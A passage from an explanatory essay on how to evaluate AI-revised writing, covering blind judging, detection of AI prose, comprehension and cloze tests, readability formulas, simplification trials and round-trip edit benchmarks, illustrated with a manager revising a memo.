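Disclosing the use of AI may reduce trust more than enjoyment. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosure reduced trust. It also cites evidence that the penalty appears when readers believe that some of the texts around them are by AI and some aren't, as is the case in an office where only some managers use AI. Telling the directors that draft 10 is "revised" might improve their opinion of it, but adding that AI revised it might lower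 their opinion, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

### When a blind test isn't blind

Removing the labels doesn't help if judges can recognize AI prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to sort articles into human and AI writing. In a batch of 60, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing identified 57 percent of the AI articles but mislabeled about 52 percent of the human ones as AI. They did little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing identified 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4 percent of the human ones. Over 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once.

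The five heavy AI users recognised AI-written articles by their formulaic structures, vague, optimistic endings, and overused AI words such as "crucial". Paraphrasing the articles with AI didn't fool them. The researchers recruited four of the five because they resembled the first successful one, so not every heavy user will be this good. The skill also doesn't always carry over to a new model. One of the five caught at least 87 percent of articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's o1-pro.

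This complicates the results from the trained writers. A commercial AI detector recognized 97 percent of the passages that models had written from a prompt, but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. When the models had not been fine-tuned, the more confidently the detector attributed a passage to AI, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it. The clichés that make AI prose recognizable may also make it worse, or the writers may have recognized AI and marked it down for that. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, account for about 16 percent of the link between detectability and preference, so both explanations remain plausible.

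Asking judges afterwards which version AI wrote has the same weakness as asking panel members which draft was revised, because a correct guess may reflect only their opinion of the text. Ferstler and colleagues found that readers guessed correctly in 17 of 30 comparisons, close to chance, but in 28 of the 30 they guessed that the version they preferred was the human one. If 80 percent of readers preferred the human version and all of them guessed that their preferred version was human, 80 percent would be right without anyone recognizing AI prose.

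It is better to test the judges' ability to recognize AI writing separately, after they have finished comparing drafts. Each judge sorts a set of unrelated texts into human and AI writing. The set should include clumsy human prose and polished AI prose, so that judges can't succeed just by assuming the better texts are human. The organizer then compares the preferences of judges who are good at recognizing AI writing with those of judges who aren't. If both groups reject draft 10, recognizing it as AI writing probably isn't the reason.

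If only the judges who are good at recognizing AI reject draft 10, they may be prejudiced, or practice may have made them sensitive to real faults. The manager can have someone replace the draft's telltale words and phrases without changing its content or order, and test that version on new judges who are also good at recognizing AI. If it does much better, the problem was the surface style. The judges' reasons are informative too. Ferstler's readers guessed correctly more often when they complained about formatting or overly literal phrasing than when they complained about a flat voice, and beliefs such as "AI overuses dashes" didn't help them.

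If the directors will notice that AI wrote the memo and trust it less as a result, a test of how well the memo works should count that reaction.

### Whose judgement should count

One argument for letting experts decide is that they notice faults that other readers feel only after meeting the same tricks many times. The trained writers agreed with each other more, which gives this some support, since purely personal tastes wouldn't match so often. But they had attended similar programmes and may have learned the same preferences there. Russell's heavy users are better evidence that exposure changes what people notice, because they had learned without training to spot stock phrases and empty endings that the others missed. However, they were looking for signs of AI, and might not have minded those endings if asked to judge quality.

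Another view is that the intended readers are the only proper judges. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play and fan fiction. A small number of heavy users generated much of it, and some repeatedly asked for variations on the same story. If nobody else will read the story, a literary expert's objection to its clichés seems irrelevant. This argument is weaker for the manager's memo. Her directors are the intended readers, but they might enjoy a smooth draft that gives them the wrong idea of the cost, and not notice that anything was missing.

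A third possibility is that first impressions differ from judgements made after rereading, whoever the reader is. Porter and Machery suggest that difficult poems reward study in a way that the imitations may not. Ferstler's results give this idea little support. When readers went back over the text in short passages, the share of judgements favouring the human translation rose only from 63 to 68 percent. That preference became statistically significant mostly because there were 772 judgements instead of 30.

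Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the trained writers a few weeks after they had judged the passages. One worried about having looked mainly for readability and chosen the easier passage over a more unusual one. But by then the writers knew which passages were by AI, and that may have caused the second thoughts. A fairer test would have readers judge the same pairs again a week later, still without being told which are by AI, and check whether their changes of mind mostly go in one direction, since random changes would go both ways.

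If directors will read a memo only once, their first impression should count most, and an expert is most useful for explaining that impression and catching what the directors overlooked. Judging a novel that people may reread, or a policy that staff will consult for years, requires people who have spent more time with the text.

### Better one by one, but more alike

Judges, whether experts or ordinary readers, cannot detect a loss of variety if they see only one text or pair at a time. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the AI ideas. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for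 novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable the story was) than stories by people who worked alone. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most.

Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar the stories were. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They compared each story with the average of the others in its group using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. They multiplied the scores by 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores for the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. The AI ideas helped individual writers but made the collection as a whole less varied.

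Part of this effect may come from length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that Liu's earlier result about Reddit comments was largely an artefact. Longer texts look more alike to the embedding model he had used, whatever they are about. Keeping 150 words of each comment instead of ten raised similarity by eight times the change he had originally reported.

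They had rated Doshi and Hauser's experiment as having a low risk of this problem, partly because it randomly assigned writers to groups, and they re-examined its stories to check that rating. They found the effect with all three embedding models they tried, at 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations. But the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer. When they controlled for length using the model from the Reddit study, the effect was 0.21 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.06. The loss of variety is probably real, but smaller than it first appeared. Anyone who runs this test on revised drafts should compare texts of similar length, since AI revisions are often longer than the originals.

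*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, reviews other research that also found less variety in writing done with AI. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with an AI model produced a less diverse set of essays. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI preserved the core content but made the writing more uniform. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work in which writing became more alike even when people used models from different companies, so giving each department a different AI system may not restore much variety.

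Doshi and Hauser's writers used AI for ideas, not to revise a finished text. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) is closer to revision. Its researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts of scientific papers and found fainter traces of the authors' native languages afterwards. They treat the result as an upper bound on the effect, because one model rewrote every abstract in full, while real authors use AI more selectively.

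A company could run a simple version of this test by collecting 30 memos from six managers, having the AI system revise them all, and removing names and other obvious clues. One group of colleagues tries to match the original memos to the managers who wrote them, and another group does the same with the revisions. If the first group does well and the second does no better than chance, the revisions have made the managers sound the same. That may be welcome in safety notices, but it is a problem if the directors rely on a memo's tone to tell when a usually calm manager is worried.

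## Testing what readers understand and can do

Performance tests measure what readers know or can do after reading a text. For example, a test can check whether a director who has just read a memo knows that she has to decide by Friday. Her answer can be marked right or wrong, even though there is no correct answer to whether draft 10 of the memo is better than draft 0.

Tests of what readers understand and can do differ in kind from ratings and preferences. If 100 people rate a memo as clear and 60 of them then give the wrong deadline, the memo seemed clear to all 100 but failed to convey the deadline to those 60.

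### A comprehension test for the memo

The manager lists what she wants her directors to take away before she looks at any revision. Someone who has read neither draft then turns the list into questions. A person who wrote the questions from draft 10 would tend to ask about what that draft emphasises and reuse its wording, which would favour its readers.

Suppose she recruits 200 managers from other companies. Chance decides which draft each person reads, and nobody reads both, because the first would teach them the answers. They then put the memo away and answer the same four questions. The results might look like this:

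| Question | Correct answer | Correct after draft 0 | Correct after draft 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the directors have to decide? | Whether to postpone the move until spring | 80% | 88% |
| By when? | Friday | 62% | 84% |
| How sure is the writer of the $40,000? | It is a rough estimate | 71% | 38% |
| What is the worry about the removal firm? | It may run late | 67% | 70% |

Both drafts average 70 percent, but the revisions changed what readers understood. Many more understood the deadline, and far fewer understood that the cost was uncertain. With 100 readers per draft, each difference has a standard error of five to seven points, so the changes of 22 and 33 points are too large to be luck, though the other two could be.

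Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. They can be corrected in the same way as panel judges' guesses about which version they read, but with four options instead of two, the formula becomes *k* = (4*h* − 1) ÷ 3, where *h* is the proportion correct and *k* is the share of readers who knew the answer. On the cost question, that share fell from about 61 to 17 percent. The correction is approximate because a tempting wrong answer such as "exactly $40,000" will attract more than an equal share of guesses.

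Some people can also answer correctly without reading anything. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, cite research showing that people can answer many questions on published reading tests this way. The manager can check by giving her questions to a few people who have seen neither draft. If 60 percent of them guess that a removal firm may run late, correct answers to that question are weak evidence that readers understood the memo.

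A company testing an AI system on many memos can give each reader several memos and randomly choose which version of each one they see. *Translating Legalese* (2023) used this design for US Supreme Court decisions. Each of 120 people read about five cases, and for each case they were randomly given either a summary by legal professionals or one that GPT-4 had written at a seventh-grade level.

### Cloze, recall, reading time and tasks

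Good questions take time to write, but the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor proposed in 1953, doesn't need any questions. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The tester takes a passage of about 300 words, often leaves the first and last sentences intact, and replaces every fifth, seventh or twelfth word in between with a blank. Readers fill in the blanks, and only the original word counts as correct. The percentage they restore indicates how readable the passage is for them. A computer can produce the test in a moment, and there is no question writer who might favour one draft.

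Critics objected that readers can fill many blanks from the neighbouring words without following the argument. At least 16 of the studies that Špetla and Foltýnek reviewed tested this, and all but three found that readers use information from outside the sentence.

For revised writing there is a more serious difficulty, which is that a cloze score depends on how predictable the words are. Information theory measures unpredictability as entropy:

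*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each word that could fill the blank. If eight words are equally likely, *H* is 3 bits and readers will restore the original about one time in eight. If only one word is possible, *H* is 0 and everyone gets it right. The words that are easiest to restore carry the least information, so an AI system could raise the memo's cloze score by replacing the removal firm's record with a stock sentence about exciting changes ahead. Readers may also restore "exactly" before "$40,000" as easily as "roughly", so the score may not reveal that a revision changed one to the other. Cloze tests are safest when two drafts have the same content, but it is often unclear whether they do.

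In a recall test, readers write down everything they remember, and markers who don't know which version each reader saw count how many of the author's points appear. Because there are no questions to give hints, the test shows which points readers picked out for themselves. But it needs readers who make an effort. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports that in pilot studies for a trial at Google, many of the paid participants' free-text answers were too brief to be useful, so the researchers switched to multiple choice.

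Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a shorter text takes less time whether or not it is clearer. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) mentions an earlier study in which people read shorter AI-simplified passages faster, regardless of how simple the passages were. For a memo, a fixed time limit is more informative. If directors typically spend two minutes on a memo and read 240 words a minute, they will read 480 words. With that limit, readers of an 800-word draft that leaves the deadline until the end will do badly on a question about the deadline, and their low score will reflect a real fault in the draft.

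The most realistic test is to have people use the text. Readers of the memo could complete the form that records the directors' decision, or enter the cost of moving now in a draft budget. A reader who enters "$40,000" with no margin has misunderstood the estimate in a way that matters. Duffy and U'Ren cite interviews that found 70 percent of Navy personnel's on-the-job reading was for immediate use like this, rather than to learn something for later.

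### Trials of simplified text

The Google trial is the largest test of whether AI revision helps people understand difficult texts. Guidroz and colleagues first refined a Gemini model's instructions over 824 automated rounds, in which other Gemini models scored its output for readability and accuracy. They then tested its simplified versions of 31 excerpts, covering six subjects, on 4,563 people with no background in the subject they read about. They randomly assigned participants to see the original, the simplified version or both, and to answer questions with or without the text in front of them. The researchers wrote two five-option questions for each excerpt without seeing the simplified versions.

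When people could see the text while answering, they got 44.3 percent of questions right with the original versions and 48.2 percent with the simplified ones, a gain of 3.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was about the same when people had to answer from memory, although scores were lower for both versions.

Most of the gain came from biomedical research articles, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points. It rose by 5.5 points in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 in law. If the overall figure weights subjects by their number of participants, accuracy must have fallen by about two points on average in the two remaining subjects (biology, and literature and philosophy), and the gain outside the biomedical articles was only about two points. The declines could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error for a single subject is around six points.

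The biggest improvement, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease. The original passage refers to "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The simplified one mentions damage to the lung tissue and explains what emphysema is. Explaining a term helps readers who don't know it, but an office memo contains few such terms, so the manager shouldn't expect a gain this large.

Simplifying a text can also remove the answer to a question. Agrawal and Carpuat took 60 paragraphs from newspaper articles, each with three questions, and had nine automatic systems simplify them. Readers could mark a question as unanswerable from the passage. The 112 readers, all native English speakers, answered 78.3 percent of questions correctly from the originals, 77.2 percent from versions that people had simplified, and 76.1 percent from the best system's versions. The worst system cut the paragraphs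 from 137 words to 74 on average, and readers of its versions answered only 20.5 percent correctly.

Agrawal and Carpuat emphasize that even with the best system, readers marked at least 14 percent of questions as unanswerable. Most of that figure probably reflects hard questions instead of lost content, because readers of the two human-written versions marked 12 to 14 percent as unanswerable. When the researchers looked only at questions that readers of both human-written versions had treated as answerable, the systems' versions supported an answer between 53 and 92 percent of the time. But usually just one person answered each question for each version, so another reader of the original might have marked some of the same questions unanswerable. Testing a second group of readers on the original would have shown how many. All nine systems are now obsolete, but the option to mark a question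 unanswerable is worth copying. The manager could add "the memo doesn't say" as a choice for every question.

Trials on patient information have produced larger gains. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 576 people without medical training one of five German hospital documents, in either the doctor's original wording or a version simplified by ChatGPT. Readers of the simplified versions answered 82.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.2 percent for readers of the originals. The gain was 27 points for an MRI report, but the difference for a pathology report could have been due to chance.

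This is close to a best case, because the researchers had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times, checked every version against a list of the original's medical content, and tested one they had confirmed was complete. They also analysed each person's five answers as if they came from five different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But about 27 percent of people given an original left before completing the comprehension questions, compared with 21 percent of those given a simplified version. If those who left were struggling, the true benefit may be larger.

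Readers don't always understand AI summaries better than summaries a person wrote for the public. In Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, 150 online workers read summaries of 50 medical and scientific abstracts. For each abstract, a person wrote one summary and AI systems wrote six, following different instructions. Readers of the human summaries answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly, while recall didn't clearly differ. But according to Neuroscience News, a study by David Markowitz found that GPT-4's summaries of scientific papers improved public understanding compared with human ones. The results may differ because people wrote the human summaries more carefully in one study than in the other.

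Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, tested summaries that AI had tailored to each reader. Fifty people each read three expert summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. They understood the tailored summaries better and rated them more highly. The expert summaries always came first, so practice could have helped, although scores jumped at the switch instead of rising steadily. A bigger problem is that participants discussed each review with the chatbot before reading the tailored summary. They might have done just as well with the expert summary after the same conversation. A fairer test would let everyone talk to the chatbot and then randomly assign them one of the two summaries. Chan and colleagues also warn that tailoring can increase the risk of invented facts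 and of reinforcing what readers already believe.

### Why a lower grade level may not help

Counting syllables is cheaper than testing people, so many organizations rely on readability formulas. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which dates from 1975 and was made for the US military, estimates the school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Giles notes in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice* that some US government agencies have required documents to meet a particular grade level, and that Microsoft Word can calculate a document's grade level. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* reports that the American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health recommend keeping patient materials at or below a sixth-grade level.

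Duffy and U'Ren tested whether lowering the grade level of a text improves understanding. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test with more familiar words and simpler sentences. Average sentence length fell from 21.3 words to 10.2, and the grade level from 11.5 to 5.5. The shorter sentences account for more than four of those six grades (0.39 × 11.1 = 4.3). Navy recruits then read either the original passages or a version with simpler words, simpler sentences, or both.

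Simplifying the text had small effects in three of the four experiments. When 230 recruits saw the questions before reading, simpler words raised the average score from 60.0 to 63.3 percent, and simpler sentences didn't help. Among 571 recruits working under time pressure, simpler words raised the weakest readers' scores by about five points. On a cloze test with 124 recruits, simplifying both words and sentences made a difference of 1.5 points. A revision helped much only in the experiment where 244 recruits read without knowing the questions and then answered from memory. Simpler words improved the weaker readers' performance by 13 percent. The version that also had simpler sentences, and a much lower grade level, helped them less.

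Yet the formula did predict which passages people understood. Among the eight passages in a given version, readers usually answered more questions correctly on those with lower grade levels, with correlations mostly between −0.57 and −0.84. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses simple words but also organizes the material well and gives examples. Shortening the words and sentences doesn't improve the organization or add examples.

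Shortening sentences can even make a text harder to understand. If an editor deletes "because" from "We should wait until spring because the removal firm often runs late" and splits the sentence in two, a readability formula rates it about three grades easier, but the reader then has to work out that the second sentence is the reason for the first.

Later studies found formulas unreliable. In the study by Guo and colleagues, three formulas showed no significant difference between the scientific abstracts and the human summaries for the public. The AI summaries scored as significantly easier than the human ones, although readers understood the AI summaries less well. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared eight formulas with people's judgements of readability and found that language models matched those judgements better. A formula can still help catch extreme cases, such as a consent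 form with 60-word sentences.

Research on legal language suggests one reason sentence length is a poor guide. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) analysed about 10 million words and found that contracts contain far more passive verbs, center-embedded clauses and rare jargon than nine other kinds of English. A center-embedded clause sits in the middle of another clause, so the reader has to remember the first half of the outer clause while waiting for the second. In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less of contract excerpts with these features than of excerpts without them.

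The sentences "The firm that the director whom we replaced chose has run late" and "We replaced the director who chose the firm that has run late" have the same number of words and syllables, so their Flesch-Kincaid grades are identical. But most people will have to read the first one twice, because its clauses are nested inside each other.

Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that lawyers struggle with such prose too. *Even laypeople use legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) found that ordinary people wrote more convoluted prose when asked to write official laws than when asked to write unofficial texts of similar complexity. This happened whether they wrote iteratively or from scratch, so repeated revision doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers think convoluted sentences may be a way to signal authority. A contract-drafting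 specialist disputes this work in Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*. He considers the 2022 findings nothing new and the study of lawyers "seriously misleading" because of flaws in its experiments. His objection is mostly about why lawyers write this way, so the recall results could still hold even if he is right.

### Feeling informed and being informed

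Readers can become more confident without understanding more. Participants in the Google trial reported how sure they were of each answer. Simplified texts raised confidence in at least four of the six subjects, including biology and literature/philosophy, where accuracy appears to have fallen slightly on average. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension.

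Guo and colleagues found a different mismatch: people understood the human-written summaries better than the AI ones but didn't rate them significantly higher on simplicity, coherence or faithfulness. The AI summaries generated with instructions that emphasized simplicity got the lowest simplicity ratings. People who rated a summary highly did tend to answer more questions correctly. But a reader who follows a summary will probably call it clear whoever wrote it, so ratings can reflect differences between readers without showing a difference between versions.

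Some of the evidence for AI simplification therefore shows less than it seems to. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a review of AI-written clinic letters, describes a study in which all 15 patient representatives preferred letters that ChatGPT had simplified. They rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 for the simplified letters and 2.61 for the doctors' letters, although four of the five readability formulas showed no significant change. The formulas may have missed a real improvement, but the patient representatives' ratings of their own understanding can't confirm it. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two randomized experiments on descriptions of treatment apps for insomnia and nicotine dependence. Simplification increased perceived understanding in both, but the researchers acknowledge that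 actual knowledge still needs to be tested.

The manager can easily measure this by asking readers how sure they are of each answer and counting those who are both sure and wrong. A director who is wrongly certain that the cost is exactly $40,000 will put that figure in a budget instead of asking about it, as she would if she knew she was confused.

### Where performance tests run out

If 95 percent of readers already find the deadline in draft 0, draft 10 can improve on that by at most five percentage points, however much clearer it is. Testers call this a ceiling effect. A two-minute limit or a day's delay before the questions makes the test harder, and is probably closer to how directors use a memo.

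Questions drawn from the author's original points also don't measure good additions. If the AI system noticed that the lease allows a cheaper date in April and added that to draft 10, none of the four questions would test whether readers learned it. If the questions came from draft 10 instead, readers of draft 0 would lose marks for not knowing about the April date. The main result is best based on the original questions, with results from any new ones reported separately.

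At $15 an hour, the average rate that Agrawal and Carpuat paid, having 200 strangers spend five minutes each on the memo would cost $250 before fees. Testing all fifty drafts of a long revision loop with 100 readers each would cost over $6,000. Strangers may also hurry, and they know less than the directors about the office and the firm. But the manager has only twelve directors, and each can take the test only once. It makes sense to save them for comparing draft 0 with the draft she plans to send, and even then only a very large difference would be convincing.

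Performance tests are of little use for fiction. They could show whether readers followed a story's plot, but a plot summary would probably score higher than the story. They also can't measure whether a memo still sounds like its author.

Persuasion is easier to measure, since the manager could ask both groups of readers whether they would postpone the move. But persuading more readers to postpone wouldn't necessarily make a memo better. Readers who believe that moving now will cost exactly $40,000 may be more willing to wait than readers who know the figure is a rough guess. The manager would need to look at these answers alongside the answers to the cost question, and be suspicious of a draft that persuaded more readers but left fewer of them understanding the estimate.

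## Comparing a text with its own earlier version

The manager can find out that "roughly" has disappeared from her cost estimate by comparing draft 10 with draft 0, without asking 200 readers. She can check whether each of her original claims is still there, even though there may be no correct answer about how good either draft is.

Tracked changes are enough to compare two versions if the revision alters only a few words. If it rewords every sentence, an important change is hard to spot among hundreds of trivial ones. Asking an AI judge whether the meaning stayed the same is also risky, because Kaliutau's judges missed more planted changes when a model had reworded the surrounding text.

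### Edits that a model can undo

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids the need for a correct answer by asking a model to make an edit and then undo it. One of the test documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would end up with the original ledger, so nobody has to decide what the ideal set of files looks like.

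Let *s* be the original document, *M* the model, *f* the forward instruction and *b* the instruction that reverses it. The model first produces *t* = *M*(*s*; *f*) and then the reconstruction *M*(*t*; *b*). Round trips with different edits can follow one another, each starting from the last reconstruction. If *r* is the document after *k* interactions, which make *k* ÷ 2 round trips, its reconstruction score is

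RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *r*)

sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1 (the published scores multiply it by 100). It should fall when a difference is harmful but not when it is harmless, so each type of document has its own parser, a program that picks out the parts that matter. For a recipe, these are the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the score. Shuffling the ingredients or changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. If the ingredients score 0.75 and the steps and tips each score 1, the recipe scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.90.

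The test, called DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, including crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through 20 interactions, or ten round trips, per document. By this measure, the models lost about half of the content on average, and the best three lost about 25 percent. Python code was the only type of document that most models preserved almost perfectly.

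| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |

Sudden losses, meaning drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip, account for more than 80 percent of the total loss for every model. The 25 percent is therefore an average of nearly intact documents and seriously damaged ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, about six runs in ten had no sudden loss, so finding a few documents in good order is weaker evidence about the rest than it seems.

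Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 were almost level after two interactions, but finished 16 points apart. Laban and colleagues conclude that short tests don't always predict long ones. Yet across all 19 models in their results, the order after two interactions is nearly the same as after 20, with a rank correlation of about 0.97. A short test is therefore reasonable for choosing between models, but it gives a poor estimate of how much of a document will survive.

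The type of damage also varied by model. In the weakest models, missing content accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the loss. In Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, it accounted for only 22 to 27 percent, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Checking whether a document got shorter would therefore miss most of the damage done by the better models.

### How far the 25 percent applies

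The result got a lot of attention, and the researchers later qualified it in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call DELEGATE-52 a stress test and point out that it doesn't measure whether users got what they wanted. They also say commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work and using specialized tools, which is plausible, but they give no figures. In their own experiment, giving four models basic tools for running code and handling files slightly lowered their scores. GPT-5.4's final score, for example, fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

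Half of the 20 interactions are reversals, which people seldom ask for. A model might split a ledger perfectly and then make a mistake when merging the files, and the score can't show which step went wrong. Ten ordinary edits could therefore well cause less loss than the full 20 interactions.

Length makes a large difference. In a separate experiment with five kinds of list-like documents, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is usually a little shorter than a word) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The manager's 500-word memo is shorter than any of these, which should help. But it is ordinary prose, and models tended to preserve prose less well than repetitive, highly structured text.

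The models are also from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have replaced the best of them. Within the study, GPT-4o finished at 14.7, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, finished at 71.5. The best current models would probably lose less than 25 percent. But newer tests with other designs still find problems. In *DocOps* (2026), AI agents did substantially worse when a task required them to keep track of more steps and preserve a document's structure. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight systems on edits in Microsoft Word, and even the strongest did worse when it had to combine several edits in one document.

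Round trips work only for edits with an exact reverse. No instruction can undo "make this more persuasive", because many different originals could have led to the same persuasive memo. The manager could still use a round trip to test the AI system before asking it to revise her memo. She could ask it to turn the memo into a table of decisions, deadlines, costs and reasons, then ask a fresh session to turn the table back into a memo. If the new memo drops "roughly", she has a reason to check that real revisions keep it.

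### Why general similarity scores miss the damage

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general measure could replace them. On 9,851 reconstructions, they compared the parsers' scores with those from several common methods. One counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Another finds the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, allowing gaps. Others use embedding models to represent each text as a list of numbers, then compare the lists. They also tried using an AI model as a judge.

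GPT-5.4 as a judge was the best method, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores. But many of these comparisons were easy because the reconstruction was much too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 comparisons where the reconstruction's length was within 20 percent of the original's, the correlation fell to 0.47, which means the judge's scores explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. Most of the other methods had correlations of around 0.4 or less.

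Methods that compare characters or words penalized harmless rewording too heavily. Embeddings and AI judges scored damaged documents too high, because a document with a wrong number in it still looks very much like the original. The second error is worse for someone checking revised drafts, because it lets damaged documents through.

This comparison assumes the parsers are correct, but they can miss things. The researchers deleted parts of documents and confirmed that the scores fell in proportion. This is good evidence that the parsers detect missing content, but weaker evidence that they detect a change of emphasis or tone. Fiction has little to parse, so the researchers had to score it with a method designed for creative writing.

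### Human and AI revisions of the same essays

A model's revision can also be compared with the writer's own, as in the essays about self-driving cars that Abdulhai and colleagues used. All 86 students had revised their first drafts after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from making a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

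One of their measures, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It uses entropy, *H*, as in the analysis of cloze tests:

JSD = *H*(average of *P* and *Q*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*)

*P* and *Q* are the word frequencies of the two texts. The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and rises as the texts share less of their vocabulary. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

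The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays. When students revised, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent. Models told to make only minimal edits used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. In embedding space, the students' essays moved short distances in various directions, while the AI versions moved further and in much the same direction, towards a region that contained no human essays. Length may explain some of that movement, since it affected embeddings in Liu and Shu's work, but length alone wouldn't explain why pronouns became so much rarer.

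Requests for grammar corrections also produced shifts that the researchers found worrying, and in some essays the conclusion changed. The models received the expert's comments with every type of instruction, so a model told to fix only the grammar also received suggestions for improving the argument. Some of the unwanted changes may come from that conflict. It can't explain all of them, because the changes in emotional language were even larger when the models received no comments.

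None of these measures shows which revisions were better. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars before arguing for them. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, replaced the four objections with a brief concession that the technology is imperfect. That made the essay less specific, but the assignment was to write something like a newspaper opinion piece, and an editor might have made the same cut. The students' smaller changes aren't necessarily a good standard, since some students may not have wanted to do more work.

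Comparing word frequencies can also miss a serious change in meaning. If "roughly" occurs once in the manager's 500-word memo and the AI system changes it to "exactly", the divergence is only 0.002 (with logarithms to base 2). Swapping "perks" and "cons" in the student's sentence that the perks do not outweigh the cons would reverse the argument, but the divergence would be zero.

Abdulhai's trial of essays about money and happiness has a different weakness. It randomly gave 55 of its 100 participants access to a chatbot, but they chose how much to use it. The increase of about 69 percent in neutral essays comes from comparing the 27 heavy users with the 45 people who had no access. People who let a chatbot write most of their essay may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The 28 light users wrote essays much like those of people without access, which could mean that light use is harmless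 or that these people cared more about what they wrote. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid the problem, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

### Chains that settle and chains that keep changing

A single revision may change a text a lot without showing what ten or fifty would do. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. Each round started from only the latest version, and "Markovian" refers to this lack of memory.

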